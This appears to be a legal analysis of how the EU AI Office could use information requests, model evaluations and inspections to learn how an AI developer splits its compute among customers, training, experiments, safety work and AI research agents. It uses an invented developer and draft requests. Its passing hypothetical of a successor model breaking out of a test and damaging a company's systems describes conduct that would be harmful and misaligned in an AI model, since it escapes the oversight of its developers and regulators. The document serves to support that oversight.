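Suppose the invented developer sells several models in the EU and is training a successor that it plans to release there. The table shows which parts of its compute relate to a model that the duties cover.

| Share of compute | Market reading | Lifecycle reading |
|---|---|---|
| 45% serving customers | Yes, for customers of models on the EU market | The same |
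| 20% large training runs | Only runs behind released models | Also the successor, from the start of its large pre-training run |
| 27% capability experiments | Mostly no | Only experiments that further develop a large model |
| 3% labelled as safety | Work on released models | Also work on the successor |
| 5% AI research agents | Arguably yes, if a released model runs the agents | Also if the successor runs them |

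The 45% is the simplest case, except that providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. The powers may therefore not yet cover the compute that serves customers of those older models.

Most of the 20% concerns the successor. On the market reading, the AI Office would have to wait for the release before asking for the training compute in the technical documentation. On the lifecycle reading, it could ask during the run. The two readings differ most for a large run that the company abandons, because on the market reading the AI Office might never be entitled to that figure.

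The 27% is hard to cover under either reading, because many experiments aren't tied to a particular model. Researchers often train small models from scratch to compare methods. A thousand such models, at 10^22 operations each, would together use 10^25, the amount at which the Act presumes systemic risk, but the presumption applies to each model separately. Each would also use only a tenth of the 10^23 operations that the Commission treats as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. The lifecycle reading therefore does little to bring these experiments within the Act.

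Other experiments start from a copy of one of the company's existing large models. The Commission could argue that these belong to that model's lifecycle, since the guidelines include the developer's later work on it. The company could reply that a copy researchers delete after a week is not a development of the product. If a third of the capability experiments were of this kind, the outcome would determine whether 9% of the company's total compute was in scope. Settling the question would require compute records that show which model each job started from. A project tag such as "research" would not be enough.

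Experiments can also produce training data for the successor. Under Recital 111, a model's training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training data that an AI model produces). The company may therefore have to count that compute towards the successor's training, even if the company budgets the work as an experiment.

For the 5%, both the model that runs the research agents and the successor they are helping to build may matter. If the agents run on a released model, their work is a use of a model on the market, and Article 55(1) covers risks from use. If they run on the successor, the market reading excludes their work unless the research is an essential internal process. The Commission is interested in the subject. According to the Commission, the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, held a special meeting on 9 October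 about loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

The unnamed official's position would give the AI Office less power than the lifecycle reading. In a quarter without an escape, the office would not enforce any duties over the successor's training. If the successor broke out of a test and damaged a European company's systems, the office could ask about the test, the safeguards and perhaps the compute available for monitoring, but it would still need a separate reason to ask about the 27%.

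Even on the market reading, some information about unreleased work could be relevant to a released model. If the developer moved chips from monitoring its released models to training the successor, the size of that transfer would help to show whether it was still managing the released models' risks properly. The developer could object that Article 2(8) excludes research from the whole Act, including the Commission's power to request information. The Commission's best answer is that it would be checking whether the developer was meeting its duties for a product already on sale, and that a figure can be relevant to those duties even if it also describes research.

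## What the Commission can ask for under Article 91

If the Commission wanted a developer's compute figures, it would most likely send an information request under Article 91. The article gives little guidance on what the Commission may ask for. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have interpreted it, so the best guide to its limits is the case law on a similar power in competition law.

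### The article step by step

The European Commission's *Article 91* page gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026. The first paragraph allows the Commission to ask a provider for the documentation that the provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55. These documents are unlikely to show how the provider divides its computing power.

The Commission may also ask for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. A request for the compute split would depend on this phrase. Because the phrase covers information as well as documents, an answer can include figures that no existing file contains. The phrase also concerns the provider's compliance, which helps the Commission because a compute split describes a company, while an evaluation under Article 92 examines a model.

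Article 91 does not require the Commission to suspect a breach. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), confirm that it can use its powers over providers before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine.

Before sending a request, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider, but the provider cannot insist on one. This would be useful for compute, because officials could find out which project tags the provider uses, which unit it uses to report compute to its board and how long it keeps its scheduler logs. They could then write a question that the provider is able to answer. The AI Office also holds less formal "technical compliance dialogues". The European Commission page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these as a first tool of choice, with formal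 powers available where they are not sufficient.

The Act's Scientific Panel can also prompt a request if it gives good reasons and the information is "necessary and proportionate" for the panel's own tasks, which include alerting the AI Office to possible systemic risks. This test depends on what the panel needs for its work, rather than on whether a particular provider complies with the Act, as in the first paragraph. The panel may therefore be the easier route to figures on AI research agents. If it were preparing advice on recursive self-improvement, it could reasonably ask how much compute several companies give to such agents, without alleging that any of them had breached a duty. A request for figures on how much compute serves customers would be harder to justify. No public source reports that the panel has prompted a request.

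Every request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The purpose matters most for a compute question, because a company or a court would check the question against it. The Act sets no minimum period for a reply. A company can ask for more time if it gives its reasons before the deadline, and having to reconstruct a quarter's compute use from logs would be an obvious reason. Its lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

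Article 91 doesn't let the Commission order a company to keep its records. If the invented developer deletes its scheduler logs after 90 days, a request about an earlier quarter may come too late. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, the Commission's AI Office can order a company behind certain AI systems (finished products such as chatbots) to retain data and documents if the company also made the underlying model. It can also enter the company's premises in the EU and examine its books and data. But these powers are for checking compliance with the rules on AI systems, and logs of capability experiments would rarely be relevant to whether a chatbot complies.

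### The monitoring power in Article 89

Article 89 allows the AI Office to take the actions necessary to monitor whether providers comply with the Act, including whether they adhere to approved codes of practice. This wording may be broad enough for the AI Office to ask for compute figures under Article 89 alone.

The Commission could certainly ask developers for information as part of its monitoring under Article 89, but it probably could not compel an answer. Article 91 attaches conditions to a formal demand, and those conditions would mean little if officials could avoid them by describing the demand as monitoring. Article 101, which sets the fines, lists failures to comply with requests under Articles 91, 92 and 93 but does not mention Article 89.

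Article 89 is more useful as support for a request under Article 91. The AI Office's task includes monitoring adherence to the Code, so it can say that this covers checking a signatory's promises on resources, such as Measure 8.2. A company would then find it harder to argue that the Code is irrelevant to assessing its compliance with the Act.

Article 89 also gives companies that build on a provider's model the right to complain about it. According to an article on Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office the facts it needs to start an inquiry. If a business customer of the invented developer found that the model's safety filters often fail at busy times, its complaint would give the Office a concrete reason to ask how much compute the filters receive.

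The procedural rules cover information that companies share "in real or near real-time" through an API or similar means, which would include a continuous feed of chip-hours by project tag. But this provision only governs how information reaches the Commission. To demand such a feed, the Commission would still need a legal ground and would have to explain why a single answer was not enough.

### The fines

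According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it fails to comply with an Article 91 request or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Christoph, writing before enforcement began, gives a maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for providers that fail to comply with information requests, but those figures come from Article 99(5), which covers false or incomplete information about AI systems. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million at the 3% rate and €200 million at the 1% rate.

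The Commission is unlikely to impose a fine near the maximum for a late or faulty compute table. It can only fine a provider that acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider the gravity and duration of the infringement. It must also send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

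The Commission can impose a fine within five years of the conduct. Each information request restarts that period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

It is less clear whether the Commission can impose daily penalties until a company answers, as it can under competition law. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it explains how to set the amount, but does not specify when the Commission may impose one.

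### The requests of August 2026

The Commission first used Article 91 in August 2026. It most likely sent the requests on 24 August and made them public on 26 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The Mondaq article gives 29 August, which cannot be right because the press had already reported the requests by then. That date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dates to the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

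The number of recipients is also slightly uncertain. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv links that number only to the copyright questions and describes the safety questions as a separate set for leading developers. Either way, not every provider received a request. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some providers.

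The safety questions covered the following subjects, according to Euractiv:

- how companies protect their models against theft by people or by AI, both physically and online
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The other group of questions was about how companies comply with EU copyright rules. According to the Mondaq article, these questions went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks on compliance. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

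None of the public accounts mentions a question about compute, though some of the subjects come close. A company describing how it monitors a released model might say how much capacity the monitoring uses, and the AI Office could follow up by requesting the figure.

ECO reports that by 9 November the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers. By then the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the testing incidents. No public source up to early December 2026 reports a decision or a fine based on any of these requests.

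### Whether a company can ignore a "simple request"

The title of the August letters matters because "simple request" has a fixed meaning elsewhere in EU law. In competition law, the Commission can ask for information by simple request or by formal decision, and only a decision requires the company to answer. The new Article 75a makes the same distinction for AI systems. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, a simple request must state that the company does not have to reply, but that any reply must be correct and not misleading.

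Article 91 makes no such distinction. The provider must supply the requested information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. The procedural rules adopted in July 2026 do not mention simple requests either. The 2026 amendments added the distinction in Article 75a, and Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reports that member states had written the exemption from answering into a draft. Lawmakers could therefore have made replies under Article 91 voluntary, but they did not.

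So the Commission can, in principle, fine a provider that ignores an Article 91 request, whatever the letter's title. The letter's wording could still affect a particular case. If the Commission wrote that replying was voluntary, the company could say that it relied on that statement and was not negligent. That defence would be weak if the letter cited Article 91 and merely had "simple" in its title.

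The Commission would probably ask again before imposing a fine. Euractiv describes a procedure in which the Commission follows an unanswered request with a second one, and the company risks a fine if it doesn't answer that. Article 91 doesn't require a second request, but sending one would remove any doubt that the title had created.

### What "necessary" means

Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main regulation on competition investigations, lets the Commission request "all necessary information" from companies. The EU courts have interpreted this phrase many times. It is reasonable to infer that they would read Article 91 in a similar way, because the Commission uses both powers, both can lead to fines, and the duties to give reasons and act proportionately apply throughout EU law.

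The most important case for drafting a request is the Court of Justice of the EU's *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016). The Commission suspected cement producers of restricting trade and coordinating prices, and sent them a very long list of questions. The Court annulled the decision requesting the information because it described the suspected infringement too vaguely, even though the Commission had been investigating for more than two years. According to Mondaq's *Court of Justice invalidates European Commission request for information in cartel investigation*, the stated reasons must be detailed enough for the company to judge whether the information is necessary, and for the courts to review that judgement. The detail required depends on the evidence the Commission has at the time. In *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's Cement judgments* (2016), Clifford Chance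 expected the ruling to restrain the Commission's less formal letters as well.

A request for compute figures should therefore name the duty that the Commission is assessing and explain how the figures would help to assess it. "To assess your compliance with the AI Act" would be a poor statement of purpose. The Commission may have some latitude in its first requests, when it knows little about a company, but it would have less after a year of dialogues and Model Reports.

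The information must also relate to what the Commission is investigating. In a case about whether the chip designer Qualcomm had sold chips below cost, the General Court (2019) upheld the Commission's request for information. According to Stibbe's *Qualcomm loses General Court battle over request for information*, the Commission has some discretion over what it considers necessary, but the information must have a "correlation" with the presumed infringement. Article 91 doesn't require the Commission to presume an infringement, so the nearest equivalent is a correlation with a duty. That is easier to establish, because the Commission can check compliance with a duty without any sign that the company has breached it. A court might therefore examine proportionality more closely.

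Qualcomm also argued that answering was disproportionately burdensome, as a summary on Mondaq describes, and that the request shifted the burden of proof onto it. The General Court rejected both arguments, and Qualcomm lost its appeal to the Court of Justice of the EU in *Qualcomm, Inc. and Qualcomm Europe, Inc. v European Commission* (2021). A large AI developer would therefore be unlikely to succeed in challenging a question about compute merely by showing that it takes a lot of work to answer. Its scheduler records most of the raw data automatically, and its managers need similar figures to plan how they use their chips.

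A broad request can be lawful. In 2020 the Commission ordered Facebook, now Meta, to produce internal documents containing certain search terms. Meta objected that the terms would also return many irrelevant documents, some of them private. The General Court dismissed the challenge in 2023 (*Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission*, T-451/20). It accepted that a search can be necessary even if some of the results are irrelevant. The Commission had also set up a special procedure for documents with sensitive personal data. Meta appealed, and a General Court judgment carries less authority than one from the Court of Justice.

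The AI Office could use this judgment to justify a request for every board paper that discusses compute allocation, even though some would prove useless. But the Meta search served an investigation the Commission had already described, so the judgment gives less support to a request for everything about compute made in the hope of finding a problem.

The last limit concerns self-incrimination. In *Orkem* (374/87, 1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can make a company provide facts and documents, even if they help to prove an infringement, but cannot make it admit the infringement. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, the AI Office may ask how many chip-hours a safety team received, even if the figure looks bad for the company, but may not require the company to agree that the amount was inadequate.

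### Calculations that a company has never made

The invented developer has no table showing how it divides its compute, so it could reply to a request that it cannot supply information it does not have.

The wording of Article 91 suggests that the Commission can ask for more than existing documents. The article mentions existing documentation separately, so "additional information" would add little if it covered only documents that the company had already written. Competition law supports the same reading. In its 2014 judgments on the cement requests, the General Court held that the Commission could ask for data that a company would have to do some work to produce, and could ask for it in a particular format. The Court of Justice later set aside several of those judgments, including the one on HeidelbergCement, and annulled the requests because the Commission's reasons for them were vague.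 It therefore did not have to settle how much processing the Commission may demand. *Opinion of Advocate General Wahl* (2015) had treated proportionality and self-incrimination as separate questions in the appeal by another producer, Buzzi Unicem.

Producing a compute split involves several kinds of work, and the case for requiring some of them is stronger than for others. Adding up chip-hours by project tag is simple arithmetic on existing records, and it would cover 95% of the hypothetical developer's compute. The Commission could probably demand it if it had a legal ground for each figure.

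Classifying the remaining 5% is harder because someone would have to examine each job that the AI research agents started and decide what it was for. If the agents had started 20,000 jobs and an engineer needed five minutes for each, this would take about 1,667 hours. A random sample of 400 jobs would take about 33 hours and give a usable estimate, if the company weighted the results by each job's chip-hours. A proportionate request would therefore allow sampling.

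The company would also have to decide what counts as safety work. Answers based on each company's own definition would be hard to compare, but if the Commission imposed a single definition, the company might have to reclassify work it had never recorded that way. The Commission would do best to avoid the word "safety" and ask about activities engineers can recognise, such as running tests for dangerous abilities or operating filters.

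A company that makes a new calculation also risks a fine if the information it provides is incorrect or incomplete. The Commission should therefore allow estimates in its request and ask for the method behind them. An honest estimate, labelled as such, is much less likely to mislead than a precise percentage with no explanation.

### Two requests to the invented developer

The drafts below apply the test. Suppose the invented developer has signed the Code, sells models with systemic risk in the EU and used 100 million chip-hours between July and September 2026. The first draft is a question about the compute the developer gives to the people who deal with systemic risk.

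> The Commission sends this request under Article 91(1) of the AI Act to assess whether you comply with your duties under Article 55(1) to evaluate your models and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Under the Code of Practice, which you have signed, the people responsible for this work must have appropriate computational resources. For the models you offer in the EU, please list each team that evaluates systemic risks or builds or operates safeguards, and state how many chip-hours it asked for, received and used between 1 July and 30 September 2026. Please explain how you counted jobs that serve several purposes, and attach any document in which your management body reviewed these amounts. You may give estimates if you describe your method. Please reply within four weeks. If you supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the Commission may fine you up to 3% of your annual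 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This request would probably be lawful. It names the duty and explains why compute is relevant to it, as HeidelbergCement requires. It covers one quarter, uses one unit and permits estimates, so the burden is modest. It asks for facts and leaves the judgement about adequacy to the Commission, in line with Orkem.

The most useful part of the answer could be the difference between the computing power a team requested and the amount it received. If an evaluation team requested two million chip-hours and received one million, the AI Office could ask which tests the team dropped. The reported share may also exceed the 3% that the company labels as safety, because the request covers filters and other safeguards that run while a model serves customers.

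The developer could still object to parts of the request. A test may serve both a released model and its unreleased successor, and the developer and the Commission may disagree about whether the Act covers the successor. Limiting the request to models on the EU market would avoid most of this dispute but would leave out some of the most important testing. If the company had not signed the Code, the Commission would have to replace the reference to the Code with one to the company's own account of how it meets Article 55.

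The second draft asks for everything.

> The Commission sends this request under Article 91(1) of the AI Act to assess your compliance with the Act. For each quarter from January 2025 to September 2026, please state how much compute you used for serving customers, large training runs, capability experiments, safety work and AI research agents. Please give each figure in chip-hours, operations and euros, and attach all scheduler logs, invoices and budget papers you relied on. Please reply within two weeks. If you supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, the Commission may fine you up to 3% of your annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

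This version contains every element that Article 91 lists, but it would be vulnerable in court. Its purpose is so general that the company cannot tell why the Commission needs any particular figure. It covers 105 figures (five categories in three units for each of seven quarters) and a log of every job, all due within two weeks. The first two quarters fall before August 2025, when providers' duties began. Most seriously, the request does not connect the 45% for customers or the 27% for capability experiments to any duty. Meta Platforms Ireland would not help the Commission much, because a broad request is easier to defend when the Commission has explained what it is looking for.

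A better draft request would cover one quarter, measure compute in chip-hours and give a separate reason for each category. The reason for asking about AI research agents could be that automated research is a possible source of systemic risk. The reason for asking about capability experiments could be, if true, that the company's forecast of its next models relies on its R&D compute. The request could leave out compute for customers and ask only about the safeguards that run alongside it. The Commission would then learn much, but not all, of how the company divides its compute.

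The Commission would have its strongest case for requesting the full split if the developer answered the first request by saying it was short of chips. Every category, including the 45% for customers, would then help show whether the developer's own choices had caused the shortage. A court could still find the request disproportionate if it demanded every log, but the developer would struggle to refuse a one-page table of chip-hours.

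## What an Article 92 evaluation can and cannot reach

When the Commission requests information, it depends on what the company writes in its answer. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office examine a general-purpose AI model directly. It is much less clear whether officials conducting an evaluation could also inspect the company's compute records.

### The two grounds for an evaluation

The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two situations in which the AI Office may evaluate a model. The first is when the Office needs to assess whether a provider complies with the Act and the information it gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient", so a company can't block an assessment by answering vaguely. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such an evaluation as an escalation from an information request.

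This ground is less useful for compute than it looks. Suppose the invented developer reports that 3% of its compute goes to safety but does not explain what it counted. The answer is insufficient, but no test of the model would show what the developer counted. An evaluation would show whether the model's safeguards work. If they do, the AI Office may no longer need the figure. If they fail, the Office has a much better reason to send a second request about the resources devoted to them.

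In the second situation, the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It can do this only for models with systemic risk, but it needs neither an earlier information request nor a suspected breach. One likely trigger is a qualified alert, in which the Scientific Panel gives the Office reasons to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel has 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Office can also act without an alert, because Article 92 introduces alerts with the words "in particular".

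A qualified alert about models that automate AI research would be the most relevant to compute. As of early December 2026, no public source reports a qualified alert on any subject.

### From consultation to access

The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which gives an opinion but has no veto.

Before requesting access, the Office may start a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing, its safeguards and "other internal procedures and measures" against systemic risk. These subjects extend beyond the model itself, so a question about the compute available for internal testing would be well within scope. But Article 92 does not oblige the provider to take part in the dialogue.

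The European Commission then requests access, giving much the same formal details as in an information request. Under its procedural rules, Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, it does this through a decision that specifies the technical means, tools and components to which the provider must give access. The decision can also set minimum requirements for latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how much work it handles in a given time). A company may therefore have to set aside chips for the evaluators, but they would not learn from this how it uses its other chips.

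The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. The draft rules had also mentioned removing such logging, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, draw on a standing list or hire experts through procurement. In assessing their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically exclude an expert, but it could make recruitment difficult, because many people who understand a large developer's research cluster have recently worked for one. The provider can send reasoned objections to an appointment.

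### How far employee-level access extends

Article 2 of the procedural rules lists the kinds of access that the Commission may request:

- access through an API
- internal access
- the source code and the model's weights (the numbers that the model learned in training)
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using the model

The article adds that access may include, but is not limited to, "all levels of access granted to employees ...". Compute records are not on the list, so an evaluator seeking them would have to rely on this phrase or on the words "internal access" and "infrastructure".

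On a broad reading, employee-level access covers whatever employees can see. An engineer at a large developer may be able to open a dashboard of chip use or search the scheduler logs, so an evaluator could do the same. The purpose of the first kind of evaluation supports this reading, since Article 92 refers to the compliance of "the provider" and some of a provider's duties concern its organisation. For example, the AI Office couldn't tell from a model's weights whether a company gives its evaluation teams enough compute, as the Code of Practice requires.

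On a narrow reading, Article 92 gives evaluators access to the model but not to the company's other files. Customers can usually only send the model requests. Evaluators could also read its weights, turn off its filters or use a version without safety training, as some employees can.

The text favours the narrow reading. Article 92(3) provides for access to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and Article 2 of the procedural rules is headed "Access to general-purpose AI models". Its last paragraph refers to the "elements" of the model necessary for the evaluation. The access must also be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. An implementing regulation can fill in the details of the Act but cannot create a new power. The broad reading would also extend a model evaluation to salaries, because somebody in the company has access to the payroll, and nobody would argue that an evaluation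 covers those.

But the narrow reading doesn't exclude every compute record. Evaluators may need a dashboard that shows how many chips a model is using, for example to find out whether its safety filters switch off under heavy load. Their access would then include the dashboard, even if it also revealed other information.

The hosting infrastructure is a harder case. Some companies use separate machines for serving customers and for research. At a company that shares its chips among all its work, as Anthropic does, the infrastructure that hosts the released model may also run the capability experiments, and a single scheduler may record both. Evaluators might see the whole cluster's jobs because nobody had built a separate view for the released model. The company could reasonably give them a filtered view, as long as the filter did not "materially impede" the evaluation. It would have a weaker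 argument for filtering if the evaluation concerned the model's internal use, because jobs the model started would then be part of the subject.

The AI Office is still working out what wide access should involve. On 27 November 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which outside evaluators spend an extended period with employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation. The call lists examples of access that might be appropriate, including access to internal-only models, internal deployment logs, monitoring systems and incident records. Compute records are not among the examples, although the list is open-ended. The workshop concerns good practice, so it would not settle what Article 92 allows, but a method that became standard could influence what the Commission considers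 necessary.

### The duty to supply information

Article 92(5) requires providers to "supply the information requested", which might seem to avoid these difficulties, although the paragraphs before it only deal with requests for access. If this wording created a separate power to demand information, the AI Office could ask for the compute split during an evaluation without relying on Article 91.

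That is unlikely. The next sentence in the same paragraph says who must provide "the access requested" on the company's behalf, so the drafters seem to have used "information" and "access" for the same thing. Article 92(4) lists what a request for access must contain, but not what a request for information must contain. The specific fine in Article 101 for obstructing an evaluation is likewise for failing to give access to the model. More plausibly, the company must supply what evaluators need to use their access, such as technical instructions or an explanation of how the filters work. That could include the number of chips the model runs on, but it is very unlikely to include the budget for next year's experiments.

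Article 14(4) of the procedural rules, on real-time sharing, does not fill the gap, because it only lets the Commission set the method and duration. If an evaluation required a live feed of the tested model's load, the Commission could use Article 14(4) to arrange one. It may first invite the provider to suggest another method.

### Inspections of books and records

To search a company's records for its compute split, evaluators would need the kind of power that competition officials have. Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission enter a company's premises, examine and copy its business records, and ask staff to explain facts or documents. Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, gives inspectors a similar power over very large platforms and search engines, and also lets them require explanations of a company's IT systems, algorithms and business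 practices. With powers like these, officials could look for scheduler logs and board papers themselves, including documents the company had not mentioned in its answers.

A company can still resist. In December 2025, the Commission carried out an unannounced inspection of the online marketplace Temu in Ireland, under separate rules on foreign subsidies. According to the law firm Sorainen (2026), the Commission's preliminary view is that Temu failed to comply with several requests for documents and information, including on its IT systems and specific business records.

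Neither competition law nor the Digital Services Act gives officials an easy way to get records about AI safety. A competition inspection must concern a suspected competition problem. Some AI developers, such as Google and Meta, also run very large platforms. According to a recital to the 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, where an AI system is part of such a platform, officials may use information obtained under one of the two laws to enforce the other only if the company agrees.

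The AI Act's own inspection power, in Article 75a, can be used only to check AI systems. It covers most well-known chatbots, because their developers also made the underlying models, with exceptions for some uses, such as policing. If inspectors lawfully found a compute record at a developer's EU premises, they could arguably also use it to check whether the company meets its duties for the model, because Article 75a(8) limits the use of information to the purpose of "this Regulation", meaning the whole AI Act.

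Regulators could not properly inspect a chatbot as a pretext for examining capability research, because the records must be relevant to their tasks and they must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection. Many developers also keep their research teams and much of their hardware outside the EU. Article 75a allows remote inspections, but the records must still be relevant to the regulators' tasks.

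The contrast supports the narrow reading of Article 92. When lawmakers wanted the AI Office to examine books and data, they gave it that power explicitly, with safeguards such as judicial authorisation where national law requires it. They did not add the same power to the rules on models. This argument has limited weight, since lawmakers wrote Article 92 two years before Article 75a, but a court would probably hesitate to read an inspection power into the word "access".

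### Interviews with staff

AP reported on 31 July 2026 that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. AP did not name a legal basis. The closest match is Article 75a(4), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It lets inspectors ask staff for oral or written explanations and record the answers. The questions must relate to the subject and purpose of the inspection.

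This inspection power covers AI systems, not general-purpose AI models as such. During an inspection, an engineer in an EU office might have to explain how a chatbot's filters work and perhaps how much compute they use, but officials would have no basis for asking her how the company divides its chips between training and safety research. Articles 91 and 92 contain no power to make an employee attend an interview.

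Employees can still speak voluntarily. Evaluators will need to talk to engineers, and a company that refused all contact might be impeding the evaluation. AP also reports that the Commission has launched a whistleblower tool, which an employee could use to send the AI Office the company's compute split without being asked. The Office could then use Article 91 to ask the company to confirm the figures, if it had a legal ground to do so.

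### What an evaluator would learn about the invented developer

Suppose the AI Office evaluates one of the invented developer's released models. The table compares what evaluators could learn from the model and its hosting infrastructure with what they would learn if, under the broad reading, they also got dashboards and logs for the whole cluster.

| Share of compute | From the model and its hosting | From the whole cluster's records |
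|---|---|---|
| 45% serving customers | Chips serving this model, but no percentage | The full share |
| 20% large training runs | A rough estimate for this model's own past training | Chip-hours for each run in the quarter |
| 27% capability experiments | Nothing | Chip-hours by project tag |
| 3% labelled as safety | The cost of filters that run with the model | Chip-hours by project tag |
| 5% AI research agents | The agents' requests, if this model runs them | Chip-hours for the jobs they started |

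The evaluators could observe the chips that serve customers, but they could not calculate what share of the developer's computing power those chips provide. The developer used 100 million chip-hours between July and September, and 45% of them, or 45 million, went to serving customers. Over the quarter's 2,208 hours, that is an average of about 20,400 chips. Even if one model served every customer and the evaluators counted every chip running it, they would also need to know that the developer was using an average of about 45,300 chips in total.

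The evaluators could infer the compute used to train the released model. For a standard language model, pre-training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, where parameters are the numbers in the weights and tokens are pieces of training text. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. On chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, that is about 14 million chip-hours at 35% utilisation and 33 million at 15%. This range is too wide to give a useful estimate of the share of the provider's computing power that went to training. The provider's technical documentation should already state the training compute, so the calculation would mainly serve to check that figure. It also concerns the wrong period, because most of this quarter's 20% went to training the successor. The evaluators could examine the successor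 only if the Act already covered it during training.

An Article 92 evaluation would not reveal the 27% of computing power used for capability experiments. Those experiments may have improved the model, but its weights don't show how many attempts failed.

An Article 92 evaluation could measure part of the compute used for safety. Evaluators who can change the system could run the same requests with and without the safety filters and compare the chip time. They could not measure the compute used for earlier tests or basic safety research.

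An evaluation would be most useful for the 5% that the research agents use. If the released model runs the agents and the evaluation concerns the risk of automated AI research, the evaluators would have good reason to read the internal deployment logs. These could show what the agents were asked to do and what commands they gave, and so help classify work that has no project tag. The chip-hours of the experiments the agents started would still be in the scheduler logs, but the AI Office could use what the evaluators learned to describe those jobs precisely and request their chip-hours under Article 91.

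### The AI Office's staff and experience

In July, a Commission official said the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38. In October, The New Indian Express reported about 125 staff in total. The two reports may count staff differently.

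The Commission wants 38 more people for enforcement. AP describes this as an expansion already under way, but Soares reports that the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The 2026 amendments entitle the AI Office to "adequate resources", again subject to the budget procedure. Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. That is more than twice the 72 people in the compliance and safety teams, some of whom may do other work.

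Besides enough staff, an evaluation of compute would need people who can read scheduler logs as well as people who can test a model. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation, Mätzler reports. It is also developing a way to score the qualifications and independence of the outside evaluators that providers use. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July workshop where experts from 19 organisations commented on the proposal. The criteria concern experience with systemic risks and evaluations, so they would not necessarily identify someone who can audit a cluster.

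As of early December 2026, no public source reports an evaluation under Article 92. The closest public example is the testing of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access in late May, but the two sides spent months negotiating the type and scope of that access. US restrictions on foreign access caused further delay. ENISA was testing the model by 10 September but was not going to receive the newer Mythos 5.1.

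The Commission attributed the result to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which suggests that it did not use its power to compel access. That power had existed since 2 August. An Article 92 decision would have set a deadline but would not have removed the US restrictions, and an unnamed EU official told AFP that the problem could arise again. Such restrictions are a greater obstacle to testing a powerful model than to obtaining a table of chip-hours, so the AI Office has another reason to seek compute figures through an information request first.

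## What state oversight offices receive

Under SB 53, developers only have to send California's Office of Emergency Services the reports that the law lists. The law doesn't let the office write its own questions to a developer and fine it for not answering, as the European Commission can. New York's RAISE Act works in much the same way as SB 53, except that the office receiving the reports can also make rules, which might cover compute.

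Both state laws cover a developer's internal use of its frontier models (those trained with more than 10^26 operations), so a company can't object, as it might under the AI Act, that it has not yet released the model.

### Incident reports in California

Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal for filing both reports of critical safety incidents and periodic summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

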